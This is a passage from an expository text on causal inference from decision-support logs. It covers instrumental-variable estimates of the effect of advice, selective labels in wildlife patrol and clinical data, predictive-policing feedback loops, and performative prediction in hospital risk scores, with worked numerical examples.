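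The best advice can also differ from the best action. *Instrument-Armed Bandits* (Kallus, 2017) constructs a case with three treatments. Five-eighths of patients take whatever the software recommends, and treatments 1, 2 and 3 give them average rewards of 1, −1 and 0. The remaining patients take treatment 1 when advised to take 1 or 2, and treatment 2 when advised to take 3. For them, the three treatments give average rewards of −4, 0 and −2. Recommending treatment 3 gives the best overall average, 0, although it is not the best treatment for either group, because the first group takes 3 and the second takes 2. If everyone had to take the same treatment, the best choice would be treatment 2, with an average of −0.625. But a developer who estimated the treatment effects perfectly and therefore *recommended* treatment 2 would get an average of −2.125, the worst result of any advice.

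### The instrumental-variable result

The division that recovered the 20 points is an instrumental-variable estimate. The instrument is the random recommendation, which shifts people's actions but has no other connection to their outcomes. *Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014) traces the method to economists of the 1920s. Statisticians had developed their theory of experiments on plots of land, where the experimenter chose the fertiliser, whereas economists studied people who choose for themselves, often because of something they know about how each choice would turn out.

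To see why the division works, let *r* be 1 if the software recommends the river and 0 if not, and let *a* be 1 if the team goes. Each team has two potential actions, *a*(1) if told and *a*(0) if not told, and two potential outcomes, *y*(1) at the river and *y*(0) elsewhere. If chance sets *r*, and *r* affects the outcome only by changing *a*, then

E[*y* | *r* = 1] − E[*y* | *r* = 0] = E[(*a*(1) − *a*(0)) × (*y*(1) − *y*(0))],

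where E means an average. For a team that does the same thing either way, *a*(1) − *a*(0) is zero, so the team drops out. For a complier it is 1. It is −1 for a defier, a team that goes to the river only when the software does *not* recommend it. If there are no defiers, the right-hand side is the compliers' share of all teams multiplied by the average effect for compliers. Their share is also the difference in the rate of going, P(*a* = 1 | *r* = 1) − P(*a* = 1 | *r* = 0), so dividing by it leaves the average effect for compliers.

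Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, proved this result and gave the complier effect its usual name, the local average treatment effect. One of their examples is the U.S. draft lottery of the Vietnam era, which randomly assigned numbers to birth dates. Comparing the later earnings of men with different numbers can show how military service affected earnings, but only for men who would have served with a low number and not with a high one.

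The result requires that the advice is random, that it affects the outcome only through the action, and that there are no defiers, meaning people who would do the opposite of whatever they were advised. The advice must also change what some people do, which is the only requirement that can be confirmed directly from a log. Imbens and Angrist write that the others must be argued case by case.

### How the assumptions fail

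Ordinary recommendations are not random, because software sends teams to the river when it expects poachers there. Planned randomisation can also fail. In Minneapolis, officers decided whether a case was eligible for the experiment and then followed the instruction on the top form of a pad. If an officer had looked at the pad first and left out a violent suspect because the next form did not prescribe arrest, the groups would no longer have been comparable.

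Advice can also affect outcomes without changing the recorded action. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) gives effort and timing as examples of what a yes-or-no record of the action leaves out. Suppose the 40 blocked teams resent an instruction they cannot carry out and search less carefully, so that their success rate falls from 20% to 10% when they receive it. The told group then has 37 successful shifts instead of 41. The difference between the told and untold groups shrinks from 10 points to 6, and the estimated effect of the river from 20 points to 12, although nothing about the river has changed. The 6-point difference still correctly measures the effect of advice, which includes the effect of the rangers' resentment.

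Dividing by the compliance difference magnifies such errors. A stray effect of one point becomes two points when advice changes the actions of half the teams, and ten points when it changes the actions of a tenth. Errors in recording actions also distort the estimate. If 10 of the blocked teams acknowledge the instruction on their radios and the log records them as having gone, the compliance difference appears to be 60 points and the estimate drops to about 17.

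Defiers cause a different problem because they can cancel out the compliers. Suppose that out of 100 teams, 40 comply with the advice and 20 defy it. Being at the river raises the chance of a successful shift by 20 percentage points for the compliers and 40 for the defiers. Telling everyone to go adds 8 successful shifts among the compliers and loses 8 among the defiers, who then stay away. The overall success rate is the same under either advice, even though the river is better for every team whose choice depends on the advice.

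Defiance need not be deliberate or perverse. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that badly designed recommendations and conflicting incentives can cause it. A ranger team that believes poachers have learned the software's schedule might sensibly avoid the places it recommends. The equivalent of defiance can also arise when an analyst uses an arbitrary administrative difference in place of a lottery. Imbens and Angrist describe a social programme in which two officials screen applicants. To rule this problem out, the more generous official would have to accept everyone the stricter one accepts, which is unlikely if they weigh several criteria differently. An analyst who compares shifts planned by two versions of a recommender faces the same difficulty, because the new version may send more teams to the river overall but keep away some that the old version would have sent.

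The assumption that cases do not affect one another can fail even without retraining. Imbens notes that a successful hunter leaves fewer animals for the others. Similarly, a patrol that clears the river of snares on Monday leaves fewer for Tuesday's patrol to find. Operators also change as they gain experience with advice. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, divide the effect of advice into the immediate effect of seeing it for the first time and the habituation effect of having seen it before. If alerts at first raise the share of correct decisions by 8 percentage points, but clinicians learn to ignore them over months of exposure and the share falls by 6, the lasting effect is a gain of 2 points.

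When chance decides in each case whether to show the alert, the clinicians in the log have seen it only part of the time and may behave differently from clinicians who always see it. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with this kind of adaptation. Trials can randomise operators rather than cases, which a later section covers.

Retraining adds another difficulty because it changes the advice operators respond to. McLaughlin and Spiess argue that people interpret a recommendation in light of the whole rule that produces it. A manager may take a hiring recommendation seriously if the software recommends few applicants, but disregard it if the software recommends everyone. Similarly, the compliers under the old version of a patrol recommender may not be the compliers under the new one, so the 20-point estimate meant to guide the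 update may not hold afterward.

### When nobody randomised the advice

Most logs come from software that always gives the same advice for the same inputs. One way to learn from these logs is to record what the operators knew. This relies on the assumption that, among cases with the same recorded information, the choice of action is unrelated to how each action would have turned out. Imbens describes this assumption, which statisticians call unconfoundedness.

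In the river example, suppose the log recorded every tip. Leaving out the 20 shifts with tips lowers the difference in the comparison by action from 35 points to 26, since the other river visits succeeded 25 times out of 50. If the log also recorded every blocked route, the analyst could leave out those 80 shifts too and get success rates of 50% and 30%, which give the correct difference of 20 points.

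Recording reasons only when teams deviate would not be enough. The Minneapolis officers, for instance, had to justify deviating but not complying. Such records would miss the tips of teams that were advised to go to the river anyway, and the blocked routes of teams that were never advised to go. Excluding only the shifts with a recorded reason would give the same 29 points. Teams would need to report tips and obstacles on every shift, preferably before seeing the recommendation, so that their answers do not depend on it.

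Even complete records cannot help if one of the actions never occurs. If the software had told every team to go to the river, the teams that respond to advice would always have gone there, and the log would contain no shifts in which they worked elsewhere.

An analyst who doesn't want to assume that the records are complete can calculate bounds, the lowest and highest effects consistent with the data. The analyst sets each missing outcome first to its worst possible value and then to its best. If all 200 teams had gone to the river, between 41 and 171 would have succeeded, because it is unknown how the 130 that went elsewhere would have done there. If all had gone elsewhere, between 31 and 101 would have succeeded. The average effect of going to the river is therefore between −30 and +70 percentage points. For a yes-or-no outcome, this interval is always 100 points wide and always includes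 zero.

The interval narrows a great deal if we use the fact that the advice was random. Among the 100 told teams, 33 succeeded at the river and 40 never went, so the river's success rate for all teams is between 33% and 73%. Results from the untold teams put the success rate elsewhere between 23% and 33%. The average effect of going to the river is therefore between 0 and 50 points. In Minneapolis, Siddique's interval for the effect of arrest on repeat violence runs from −49.4 to +50.6 points without assumptions, and from −25.9 to −4.9 if the assignment was random.

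Assumptions about why operators deviate can narrow the bounds further. When Siddique assumes that officers departed from the form only with high-risk suspects, the upper end of the interval moves from −4.9 to −9.1 points. Siddique finds support for mandatory arrest even under minimal assumptions, but sampling error weakens the case. Assuming only random assignment, the 90% confidence interval reaches +2.9 points. It excludes zero only under the high-risk assumption, where its upper end is just −0.5 points.

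In the river example, operators do not always choose the better option, since half the teams do better at the river but stay away unless told to go. Assuming that they always choose it would shrink the interval from 100 points to 36, running from −15.5 to +20.5, even without using the randomisation in the river log. Imbens discusses an economic model that makes this assumption, in which people choose between hunting and fishing according to which would bring them the larger catch. He considers that model implausible too, because people rarely know in advance how each choice would turn out.

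Sensitivity analysis measures how much hidden information it would take to overturn an estimate. River visits succeeded 59% of the time and shifts elsewhere 24%. If visits following a tip succeed 80% of the time, and visits without one do no better than shifts elsewhere, tips would explain the whole difference only if they prompted about 43 of the 70 river visits. If the rangers remember roughly 20, tips alone cannot account for it. The calculation covers only the hidden factor that the analyst thought of, so it leaves out others, such as teams staying away because of mud.

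The most reliable remedy is to partly randomize future advice. The probabilities can vary from case to case, provided the software logs them. Suppose it recommends the river with a probability of 80% on 100 shifts that follow recent finds there, and 20% on 100 other shifts. On the first kind of shift, teams succeed 50% of the time with the recommendation and 40% without it. On the second kind, they succeed 20% of the time with it and 10% without it. The recommendation raises the success rate by 10 percentage points in both situations, but a simple comparison gives 44% with it and 16% without it, because most shifts with the recommendation followed recent finds. The analyst can correct this by dividing each success by the probability of the advice the team received. This gives 40/0.8 + 4/0.2 = 70 successes out of 200 with the recommendation and 8/0.2 + 8/0.8 = 50 out of 200 without it, a difference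 of 10 points.

For systems with too many possible outputs to store the probability of each, *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* proposes logging one alternative the system could have shown and how likely it was relative to the output it did show. In a recommender with human operators, this method would measure the effect of advice. Measuring the effect of action would still require the assumptions above and a record of what operators did.

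Randomising gives some operators advice that the developer believes is worse. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies how to balance the loss from worse advice against the reliability of later estimates, for systems such as podcast recommenders. In the river example, if the park withheld the recommendation on half of its shifts, it would need about 700 shifts to have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point effect of advice at the usual 5% significance level, and would lose about 36 successful shifts. If it withheld the recommendation on only 5%, it would lose about 18 but need about 3,600 shifts. A park could also randomise only when the software rates two sectors almost equally. It would then lose very few successful shifts, but the results would apply only to near-ties, where the choice of sector matters least.

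## Outcomes recorded only where someone looked

In the river example, a shift counted as a failure if the team found no snares. But the team may have walked past some, and other places were never checked. Such records have selective labels, meaning they contain outcomes only for cases where somebody acted or looked. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives other examples. A hiring algorithm gets feedback only on the people a company hired, and a model of reoffending only on prisoners who got out. The missing outcomes in the previous section belonged to actions nobody took. With selective labels, the log also lacks things that did happen, such as a poacher setting a snare where no ranger went.

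### What a patrol database shows

Rangers patrol to enforce the law, not to survey the park. *Evidence of deterrence from patrol data* (Dancer, Keane and colleagues, 2022) explains that they therefore go where they expect to find offences and spend more time near their posts. In Uganda, rangers patrol only about 60% of the protected areas each year, according to *Adversary models account for imperfect crime data* (Gholami, Mc Carthy and colleagues, 2018). A map of recorded snares depends on both where poachers set them and where rangers walked, and the two cannot be separated using the map alone.

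Even when rangers visit a cell, they can miss the snares in it. If they find a snare, there has certainly been poaching, but Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, cite an estimate that rangers remove only 10% of snares. The longer rangers search without finding any, the less likely it is that the cell contains snares. Suppose that 20% of cells contain snares, and that each kilometre walked through such a cell gives a 20% chance of finding them. The chance that a cell contains snares is still 17% after one kilometre without a find and below 3% after ten, but both cells would have the label 0.

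A cell may also be empty because of earlier patrols. In seven years of records from Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park, Xu, Perrault and colleagues found that heavier patrolling of a cell lowered the chance of finding poaching there the next month. Heavier patrolling of neighbouring cells raised it, apparently because some poachers had moved. The evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Dancer and colleagues studied four parks, and after patrolling increased, rangers found fewer snares in one park and fewer people in two.

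PAWS handles doubtful negatives with iWare-E, which Gholami and colleagues introduced. It trains several models, each on all the cells where rangers found poaching and on the cells where they found none after walking at least a threshold distance. The threshold differs from model to model, ranging from 0 to 7.5 km in the original version. To predict what a patrol of a given length would find, iWare-E averages the predictions of the models whose thresholds are no longer than that patrol. Xu and colleagues later replaced this rule with weights chosen by testing on held-out records.

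Dropping negatives from lightly patrolled cells can make a model overestimate the risk there. If rangers find snares in 5 of 100 such cells, a model trained without the other 95 has only positive examples of that terrain and may rate all of it as dangerous. Averaging its predictions with those of models that keep the 95 reduces this error but does not remove it.

In Xu and colleagues' tests on past records, iWare-E raised the AUC by 0.10 on average. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the records held out for testing came from the same kind of patrol as the training records, so a model could score well by predicting where rangers find snares, even if poachers set just as many elsewhere.

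### Field tests in Uganda and Cambodia

A better test is to send rangers to places they have seldom patrolled. Xu and colleagues did this at Murchison Falls and Srepok. They chose areas that the model rated as high, medium or low risk and did not tell the rangers the ratings. The table gives the number of cells with signs of poaching out of the number patrolled.

| Trial | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
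|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 (33%) | 5 of 21 (24%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 (47%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 (33%) | 5 of 40 (13%) | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 (32%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | None |

Chance alone would rarely produce differences this large. The p-value is about 0.01 for Murchison Falls, and 0.02 and 0.007 for the two Srepok trials.

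The first Murchison Falls trial is hard to interpret because rangers walked further in each high-risk cell. Per 100 km walked, they found signs of poaching in 8 high-risk cells and 16 low-risk ones. That comparison is biased against the model, since a cell counts only once however long rangers spend in it, and the low-risk figure is based on two finds. Effort was more even at Srepok, where rangers in the second trial covered 89 km in low-risk cells, finding nothing, and only 72 km in high-risk ones.

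The Srepok trials also suggest that the park's older records missed a lot of poaching. Over six years, only 155 of 43,269 records (0.36%) were positive. In the first trial, rangers found signs of poaching in 19 of 118 cells (16%), although they covered less ground per cell than the older patrols did on average. Poaching may have increased, and the park manager's criteria for the test areas, such as being near roads, may have favoured places that poachers use. But Srepok's rangers travel by motorbike, which makes snares easy to miss, and they may have searched more carefully when asked to visit particular blocks.

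### The urn model

Retraining on selective labels can make them more selective, because the new version's advice influences where people look next. Ensign and colleagues study this with an urn of coloured balls, which represents the crime records of a police force with one officer and two areas:

1. The urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each one in area B.
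2. Each day the software draws a ball at random and puts it back. The officer patrols the area of that colour.
3. The officer discovers a crime with a probability that depends on the area.
4. After a discovery, the software adds a ball of that colour. Otherwise the urn stays as it was.

The share of red balls is both the model's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A the next day.

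Suppose crime is equally common in both areas. If the officer chose between them by coin toss each morning, the records would approach an even split. In the urn, the share of red balls settles at a random value, and the starting balls determine how likely each value is. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If old records supply 60 red balls and 40 black ones, the share will probably end up near 60%, and further patrolling will not correct it.

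Now suppose the officer discovers crime on 60% of visits to A and 40% of visits to B. The correct share for A is 60%. But at that share, the officer visits A more often and is also more likely to find crime on each visit, so A gets an average of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 new balls a day and B gets 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. More than two-thirds of the new balls are red, so A's share rises and the officer goes there even more often. Ensign and colleagues prove that the share of the area with more crime tends to 100%, even if the discovery rates are 10% and 11%.

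This shift may take a very long time. Starting from ten balls of each colour, with discovery rates of 60% and 40%, A's share typically reaches 90% after several thousand discoveries. With rates of 10% and 11%, the same shift would usually take more than a billion discoveries. Models that discard old records shift faster, because each new discovery makes up a larger part of the records they keep.

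Whether the runaway is a mistake depends on what the police want. Ensign and colleagues assume that each area should get patrols in proportion to its crime. In this model, a police chief who cared only about the number of discoveries would be right to send every patrol to A. But the chief would be unable to notice a rise in crime in B, and the residents of A would face all the searches and arrests even though B has 40% of the crime.

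Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn on data from Oakland. One district had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1. Lum and Isaac (2016) had used public health surveys to estimate drug use at 3.69 incidents a day in the first district and 2.36 in the second, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. In the simulation, the urn eventually sent every patrol to the first district, which should have received 61% of them based on estimated drug use.

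Calls from the public weaken the effect because residents can report crimes regardless of where the officer is. If reports match the true crime rates and count as much as discoveries, A's share in the 60–40 example settles at about 65%.

### Discounting by the chance of a visit

The remedy is to give a discovery less weight the more likely the visit that produced it. In the urn, the software draws a second ball after each discovery and adds the new ball only if the second one is of the other colour. If 90% of the balls are red, it discards 90% of the discoveries in A and 10% of those in B. When A's share is *x*, the average number of new balls per day is

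A: *x* × 0.6 × (1 − *x*)

B: (1 − *x*) × 0.4 × *x*

Both lines contain *x*(1 − *x*), so new balls are added in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4 whatever *x* is, and A's share settles at 60%. A developer can instead keep every discovery and weight it, as in the previous section, by dividing it by the probability of the visit that produced it. Reports need no adjustment, because they do not depend on where the officer went.

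In the Oakland simulations, the corrected urn settled near the right shares. Ensign and colleagues then applied the correction to PredPol, a commercial crime-prediction program, by filtering its input data. PredPol's predictions varied wildly between runs without the filter, but fluctuated around the correct values once it was added.

The correction works only if every area has some chance of a visit. If B has only a 1% chance, each discovery there counts 100 times, which makes the estimate erratic. The correction also assumes that the officer is equally good at finding crime in both areas.

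### When officers follow half the advice

The urn's officer always goes where the software says. Suppose instead that officers follow the software on half of all days and on the other days toss a coin between A and B. They still discover crime on 60% of visits to A and 40% of visits to B. If A's share of the records is *x*, they visit A with probability 0.5*x* + 0.25. The share stops changing when A gets the same share of new discoveries as it already has of the records:

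*x* = 0.6(0.5*x* + 0.25) / [0.6(0.5*x* + 0.25) + 0.4(0.75 − 0.5*x*)]

The solution is about 0.69, so the model's share for A settles near 69%. The true share is 60%, and under full compliance the model's share would run away to 100%. The officers spend 59% of their days in A, close to the true share, but only because the coin tosses offset the model's error. If a manager saw the good results and made the advice compulsory, the model's share would start climbing towards 100% again.

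Real officers have habits, and these affect the result. If they spend 80% of their free days in B, the model's share for A settles at 38%, and B looks more dangerous. If they spend 80% of their free days in A, A's share settles at 89%. If they choose between the areas in proportion to their own past discoveries, they follow the same records as the software, so A's share goes to 100%, as it would if they had complied every day.

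A log of where officers went lets the developer correct for their habits. Dividing each discovery by the actual chance of a visit gives 60% whenever officers keep visiting both areas. If the developer has only a log of recommendations and divides by the chance that the software recommended the area, the result is 57% when officers toss a coin on their free days and 46% when they favour B. The 46% figure again puts the areas in the wrong order.

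Even a complete log of visits does not correct for tips, which would inflate B's discovery rate as they did in the ranger example. Officers' deviations help correct selective labels when they are independent of both the model and that day's crime, and when someone records where the officers went.

### The Baltimore simulation

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulates feedback with real crime records from Baltimore. Starting on 1 January 2019, the software assigns 40 or 400 officers to neighbourhoods each day for 300 days. One officer has a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the neighbourhood, and two officers together have a 75% chance. The next day's assignments depend on past records and the crimes officers detected. In half of the settings, residents also report a random 40% of crimes.

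The study compares PredPol with two ordinary hot-spot maps, one based on the past month's crimes and the other on a longer history that began with a year of records. It varied the number of officers, the reporting and the types of crime to create eight settings. Police became more unevenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight settings with PredPol, in six with the one-month map and in three with the longer-history map. Police forces therefore cannot avoid feedback by going back to simple maps.

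Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol nevertheless detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In five, it also had the smallest average gap in police share between Black and White neighbourhoods. But by the last day, the longer map was detecting the most crime in six settings. A trial lasting a few weeks could therefore favour PredPol even if the map would do better in the long run.

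The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the data included. When Semsar and colleagues used only aggravated assaults, PredPol shifted officers towards Black neighbourhoods over time. When they used all types of crime, it shifted officers towards White neighbourhoods in most settings, although Black neighbourhoods still got more police on average in most simulations. Lum and Isaac's earlier simulation of Oakland, which covered only drug crime, had shown police concentrating on minority neighbourhoods.

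It is hard to say how much of this is feedback, because the pattern of real crime changed over the 300 days. None of the eight settings recorded every crime, so there is also no run without selective labels for comparison. The simulation treats the city's database as a complete list of crimes, although earlier policing affected which crimes were recorded in it. The simulated officers always go where the software sends them and deter no crime, and residents unrealistically report crimes at the same rate everywhere. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which models trained only on victims' reports predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims rarely call the police.

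### Tests that nobody ordered

If nobody orders a sodium test for a hospital patient, the patient's sodium level goes unrecorded. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, show that the resulting error in a model's measured performance depends on which results are missing. In their simulations, a model with a true AUC of 0.84 still had a measured AUC of 0.84 when results were missing at random. The measured AUC fell to 0.68 when results existed mainly for patients who were hard to predict, and rose to 0.91 when they existed mainly for patients who were easy to predict. The next section covers a different problem, in which treatment prevents the event a model predicted.

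If the chance that a result is recorded depends on the result itself, the AUC stays correct but the predicted risks look wrong. Suppose the log contains every normal result but only half of the abnormal ones. Abnormal results then seem rarer than they are, and a model that predicts risk accurately appears to overestimate it.

Corbin and colleagues then trained models on Stanford hospital records to predict the results of three blood tests: haematocrit, troponin I and sodium. The intended software would advise clinicians to cancel a test if the model was nearly certain of the result. If clinicians comply, the easy cases disappear from the log and the measured AUC falls, by up to 20% in the simulations, which could lead a hospital to scrap a good model.

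A developer might try to correct for the missing results using the compliance rate. Suppose the software advises against a test for 1,000 patients, 50 of whom would have an abnormal result. Clinicians order the test anyway for 100 patients who look unwell, and 30 of those results are abnormal. Since compliance is 90%, the developer counts each of the 100 results ten times and estimates that 300 of the 1,000 patients would have had abnormal results. The estimate is too high because clinicians chose whom to test partly by how ill the patients looked, which nobody had recorded.

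Corbin and colleagues propose withholding the advice at random instead. If the software gives no advice for 5% of the 1,000 patients, clinicians go ahead with 50 tests, of which two or three will typically be abnormal. The developer ignores the tests that clinicians ordered against advice and counts each of these abnormal results 20 times, which gives the right answer on average. But with so few results, one extra abnormal test adds 20 to the estimate, and withholding advice more often would lead to more unnecessary tests.

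### Patrols that also gather data

A park can also fill gaps in its records on purpose, by sending some patrols to places it knows little about. The 2019 version of PAWS could instead steer patrols away from places with few records, by lowering a cell's score in proportion to how uncertain the prediction was. Xu and colleagues chose this approach because rangers want patrols that are likely to find snares, which makes sense for next month's patrols but leaves the gaps in place.

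Xu, Bondi and colleagues (2021), in *Dual-Mandate Patrols*, originally planned to send rangers wherever the model was most uncertain. Conservation experts objected that rangers could not afford to spend time purely on gathering data while poaching continued. The researchers therefore designed an algorithm, LIZARD, for patrols that have to do both jobs. It scores each option by its average success so far plus a bonus for uncertainty:

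score = average success + √(3 ln *t* / 2*n*)

Here *t* is the number of days so far and *n* is the number of times rangers have tried the option. Suppose that after 100 days rangers have visited one sector 80 times and found snares on 40% of those visits, and have visited a second sector 20 times and found snares on 20%. The scores are about 0.69 and 0.79, so the next patrol goes to the second sector despite its poorer record. If patrols keep finding little there, the bonus shrinks and they return to the first sector.

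With many cells, trying every option would take too long. LIZARD therefore assumes that places with similar terrain have similar chances of a find, so rangers who visit one also learn about the others. Xu, Bondi and colleagues tested it in simulations based on Srepok's records, in which rangers started with 50 days of past data. They scored each method so that a fixed plan based on the past data alone would get 0 and the best possible plan would get 100. LIZARD scored between 57 and 80 after 200 days, depending on the number of cells and teams, and between 71 and 93 after 500 days. An earlier algorithm, MINION, scored below zero in every Srepok setting, so its exploration led to worse results than following the fixed plan.

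The simulated park was a model fitted to what rangers had found at Srepok, so it reproduced the gaps and missed snares in those records. The simulated poachers did not react to patrols. The simulated rangers went wherever LIZARD sent them, whereas real teams may skip a distant sector with a poor record, which is where the algorithm needs patrol data.

### What operators can learn about the software

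Selective labels also affect how operators judge the software. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, model a doctor who uses a machine's advice to decide whether to perform biopsies. The doctor does not know whether the machine's judgement is better than their own, and revises their view as results come in. But only a biopsy can show whether the machine was right, so the doctor learns nothing about the machine's accuracy from patients who do not have one.

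Suppose a good machine flags 90% of patients with cancer and 10% of those without it, while a poor one flags 70% and 20%. The doctor starts out trusting the machine, which is good, and performs a biopsy only when it flags a patient. Of 100 patients, 10 have cancer. The machine correctly flags 9 of them and wrongly flags 9 healthy people. Each confirmed cancer multiplies the odds that the machine is good by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and each false alarm multiplies them by 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. After 100 patients, the odds have fallen by a factor of about 50. If the doctor had known the truth about all 100, including the 81 healthy people whom the machine correctly cleared, the odds would have risen by a factor of nearly 90.

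As the doctor's trust in the machine falls, they start to rely on their own judgement and biopsy some patients whom the machine had cleared. Many of these patients turn out to be healthy, so trust recovers and the cycle starts again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if the condition is rare enough, a doctor whose machine is better than they are never settles on whether to trust it. With the numbers above, this happens if fewer than about 23% of patients have cancer.

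A doctor can mistake a poor machine for a good one if the condition is common. With the same numbers, suppose that 60 of 100 patients have cancer and the doctor trusts a poor machine, which flags 42 patients with cancer and 8 without. The doctor never finds out about the 18 cancers the machine missed, so the confirmed cancers outweigh the false alarms, and the doctor's estimate of the odds that the machine is good rises about 150-fold. Above a prevalence of about 44%, the doctor may settle permanently on this wrong belief.

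Real doctors can do somewhat better than the doctor in the model, who ignores how many patients the machine flags. In the first example it flags 18, which would suggest a good machine, since a poor one would flag about 25. Some missed cancers also come to light later, when patients return with symptoms, but these clues may be slow or incomplete. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, concludes from the result that people may keep overruling a better machine because they have never seen the cases that would have changed their minds, not necessarily because they distrust machines.

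## Predictions that change the outcomes used for retraining

Hospitals record whether an intensive care patient lived or died, whatever the staff did about a warning, but these records can mislead a developer because acting on the warning may have changed the outcome. For example, software might warn that a patient's kidneys are about to fail, so the doctor changes the patient's drugs and the kidneys recover. The log then shows that the patient had signs of impending kidney failure but that the kidneys did not fail. A model retrained on many such records learns that patients with these signs are safe.

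*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines performative prediction as a situation where making a prediction can change reality. One of its examples is a forecast of the fastest route, which becomes wrong when enough drivers follow it to congest the road. Similarly, a patrol that deters poachers from a high-risk sector changes the next model's estimate for that sector.

A prediction can also bring about the event it forecasts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) contrasts two hospital models. If one predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, staff may prevent it. If the other predicts death, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. Retraining on the prevented readmissions makes a model underestimate risk, while the deaths seem to confirm predictions that may have been wrong.

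### An alert that works too well

Consider an invented group of patients who have a 40% risk of a serious complication without the software. Treatment halves the risk. The software issues an alert when it predicts a risk of at least 30%, and clinicians treat these patients only after an alert. Assume for now that whether they follow it has nothing to do with how ill the patient is. If the compliance rate is θ, the share of the group that has the complication is

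recorded risk = 0.2θ + 0.4(1 − θ) = 0.4 − 0.2θ

At 70% compliance, the recorded risk is 26%. A model retrained on these records predicts 26% for the group, which is below the 30% threshold, so it stops issuing alerts and the risk returns to 40%. At 40% compliance, the recorded risk is 32% and the alerts continue. The switch occurs at 50% compliance, where the recorded risk, 0.4 − 0.2θ for compliance rate θ, equals 0.3.

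If the developer retrains the model again after the period without alerts, the model estimates a 40% risk and the alerts come back. At 70% compliance, the complication rate alternates between 26% and 40%, with an average of 33%. The hospital with 40% compliance has a steady rate of 32%, so its patients do slightly better although its clinicians ignore most alerts. Even full compliance gives an average of 30%, because the rate alternates between 20% and 40%.

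Higher compliance protects more patients while the alerts continue, but it removes more of the evidence that the alerts are needed. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) derives a more general trade-off between how much a model changes the data it learns from and how well it can generalise from those data.

Some groups lose their alerts sooner than others. If *R* is a group's risk without alerts, *T* the threshold and *e* the share of the risk that treatment removes, the switching point is

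θ = (1 − *T*/*R*)/*e*

For a group with a 32% risk, just above the threshold, alerts stop once compliance passes 12.5%. A group with an 80% risk always keeps getting alerts, because its recorded risk is still 40% when every clinician complies. More effective treatment lowers the compliance level at which alerts stop. If treatment removed three-quarters of the risk in the original group, alerts would stop once compliance passed 33%.

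### Repeated updating

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, give a formal account of this cycle. Let *f* be a patient's risk when no score is in use, and let *h*(ρ) be the risk once clinicians have seen a score ρ and acted on it. In what Liley and colleagues call naive updating, the developer fits each new score to the latest outcomes and ignores the effect of the previous score. If the fit is perfect, the scores are

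ρ₀ = *f*, ρ₁ = *h*(ρ₀), ρ₂ = *h*(ρ₁), and so on.

The first score estimates patients' risk without the software. Each later score estimates the risk among patients whose clinicians were responding to the previous score. But when the new score replaces the previous one, clinicians respond differently.

Liley and colleagues assume that a higher score leads to more intervention, so *h* falls as ρ rises. A high score is therefore followed by a low one, and the low one by a high one. Exactly one score, *z*, correctly predicts the risk after clinicians have acted on it, so that *h*(*z*) = *z*. If *h* falls by a percentage point or more for each point the score rises near *z*, the scores end up alternating between two values. If it falls more slowly than that throughout the range, they settle at *z*. The proof covers smooth responses, not the sudden jump at an alert threshold, but the group with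 70% compliance alternates in the same way.

A risk score that stabilises over repeated retraining can still be a poor guide to treatment. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* of patients whose risk of an event is 50% untreated and 10% treated. If their chance of treatment equals the score, successive scores are 50%, 30%, 38% and 35%, and they settle near 36%. That final score is accurate, since 36% of these patients have the event. But they need treatment as much as before, and their chance of getting it has fallen from 50% to 36%.

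Naive updating can also hide a cause of harm. In another example from Liley and colleagues, a score shows that a certain drug raises the risk of emergency admission, so doctors take patients off it. The developer then fits a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and their later admissions, so the drug looks safer than it is. Liley and colleagues also prove that a better method of fitting can produce a score that performs worse in use, which might lead a hospital to reject a real improvement.

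Theorists have found conditions under which repeated retraining converges, but they usually assume that the developer sees everyone's outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining can fail to converge under those conditions when some people's outcomes are missing, as in the previous section.

### Simulations with hospital records

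Two research groups simulated these effects with real patient records. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) studied predictions that cause the outcomes they predict. They used records of 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model wrongly predicted that a survivor would die, and the simulated clinician trusted it, the researchers changed the record to a death, as if the patient had received only palliative care. They then updated the model on the altered records and tested it on unaltered ones.

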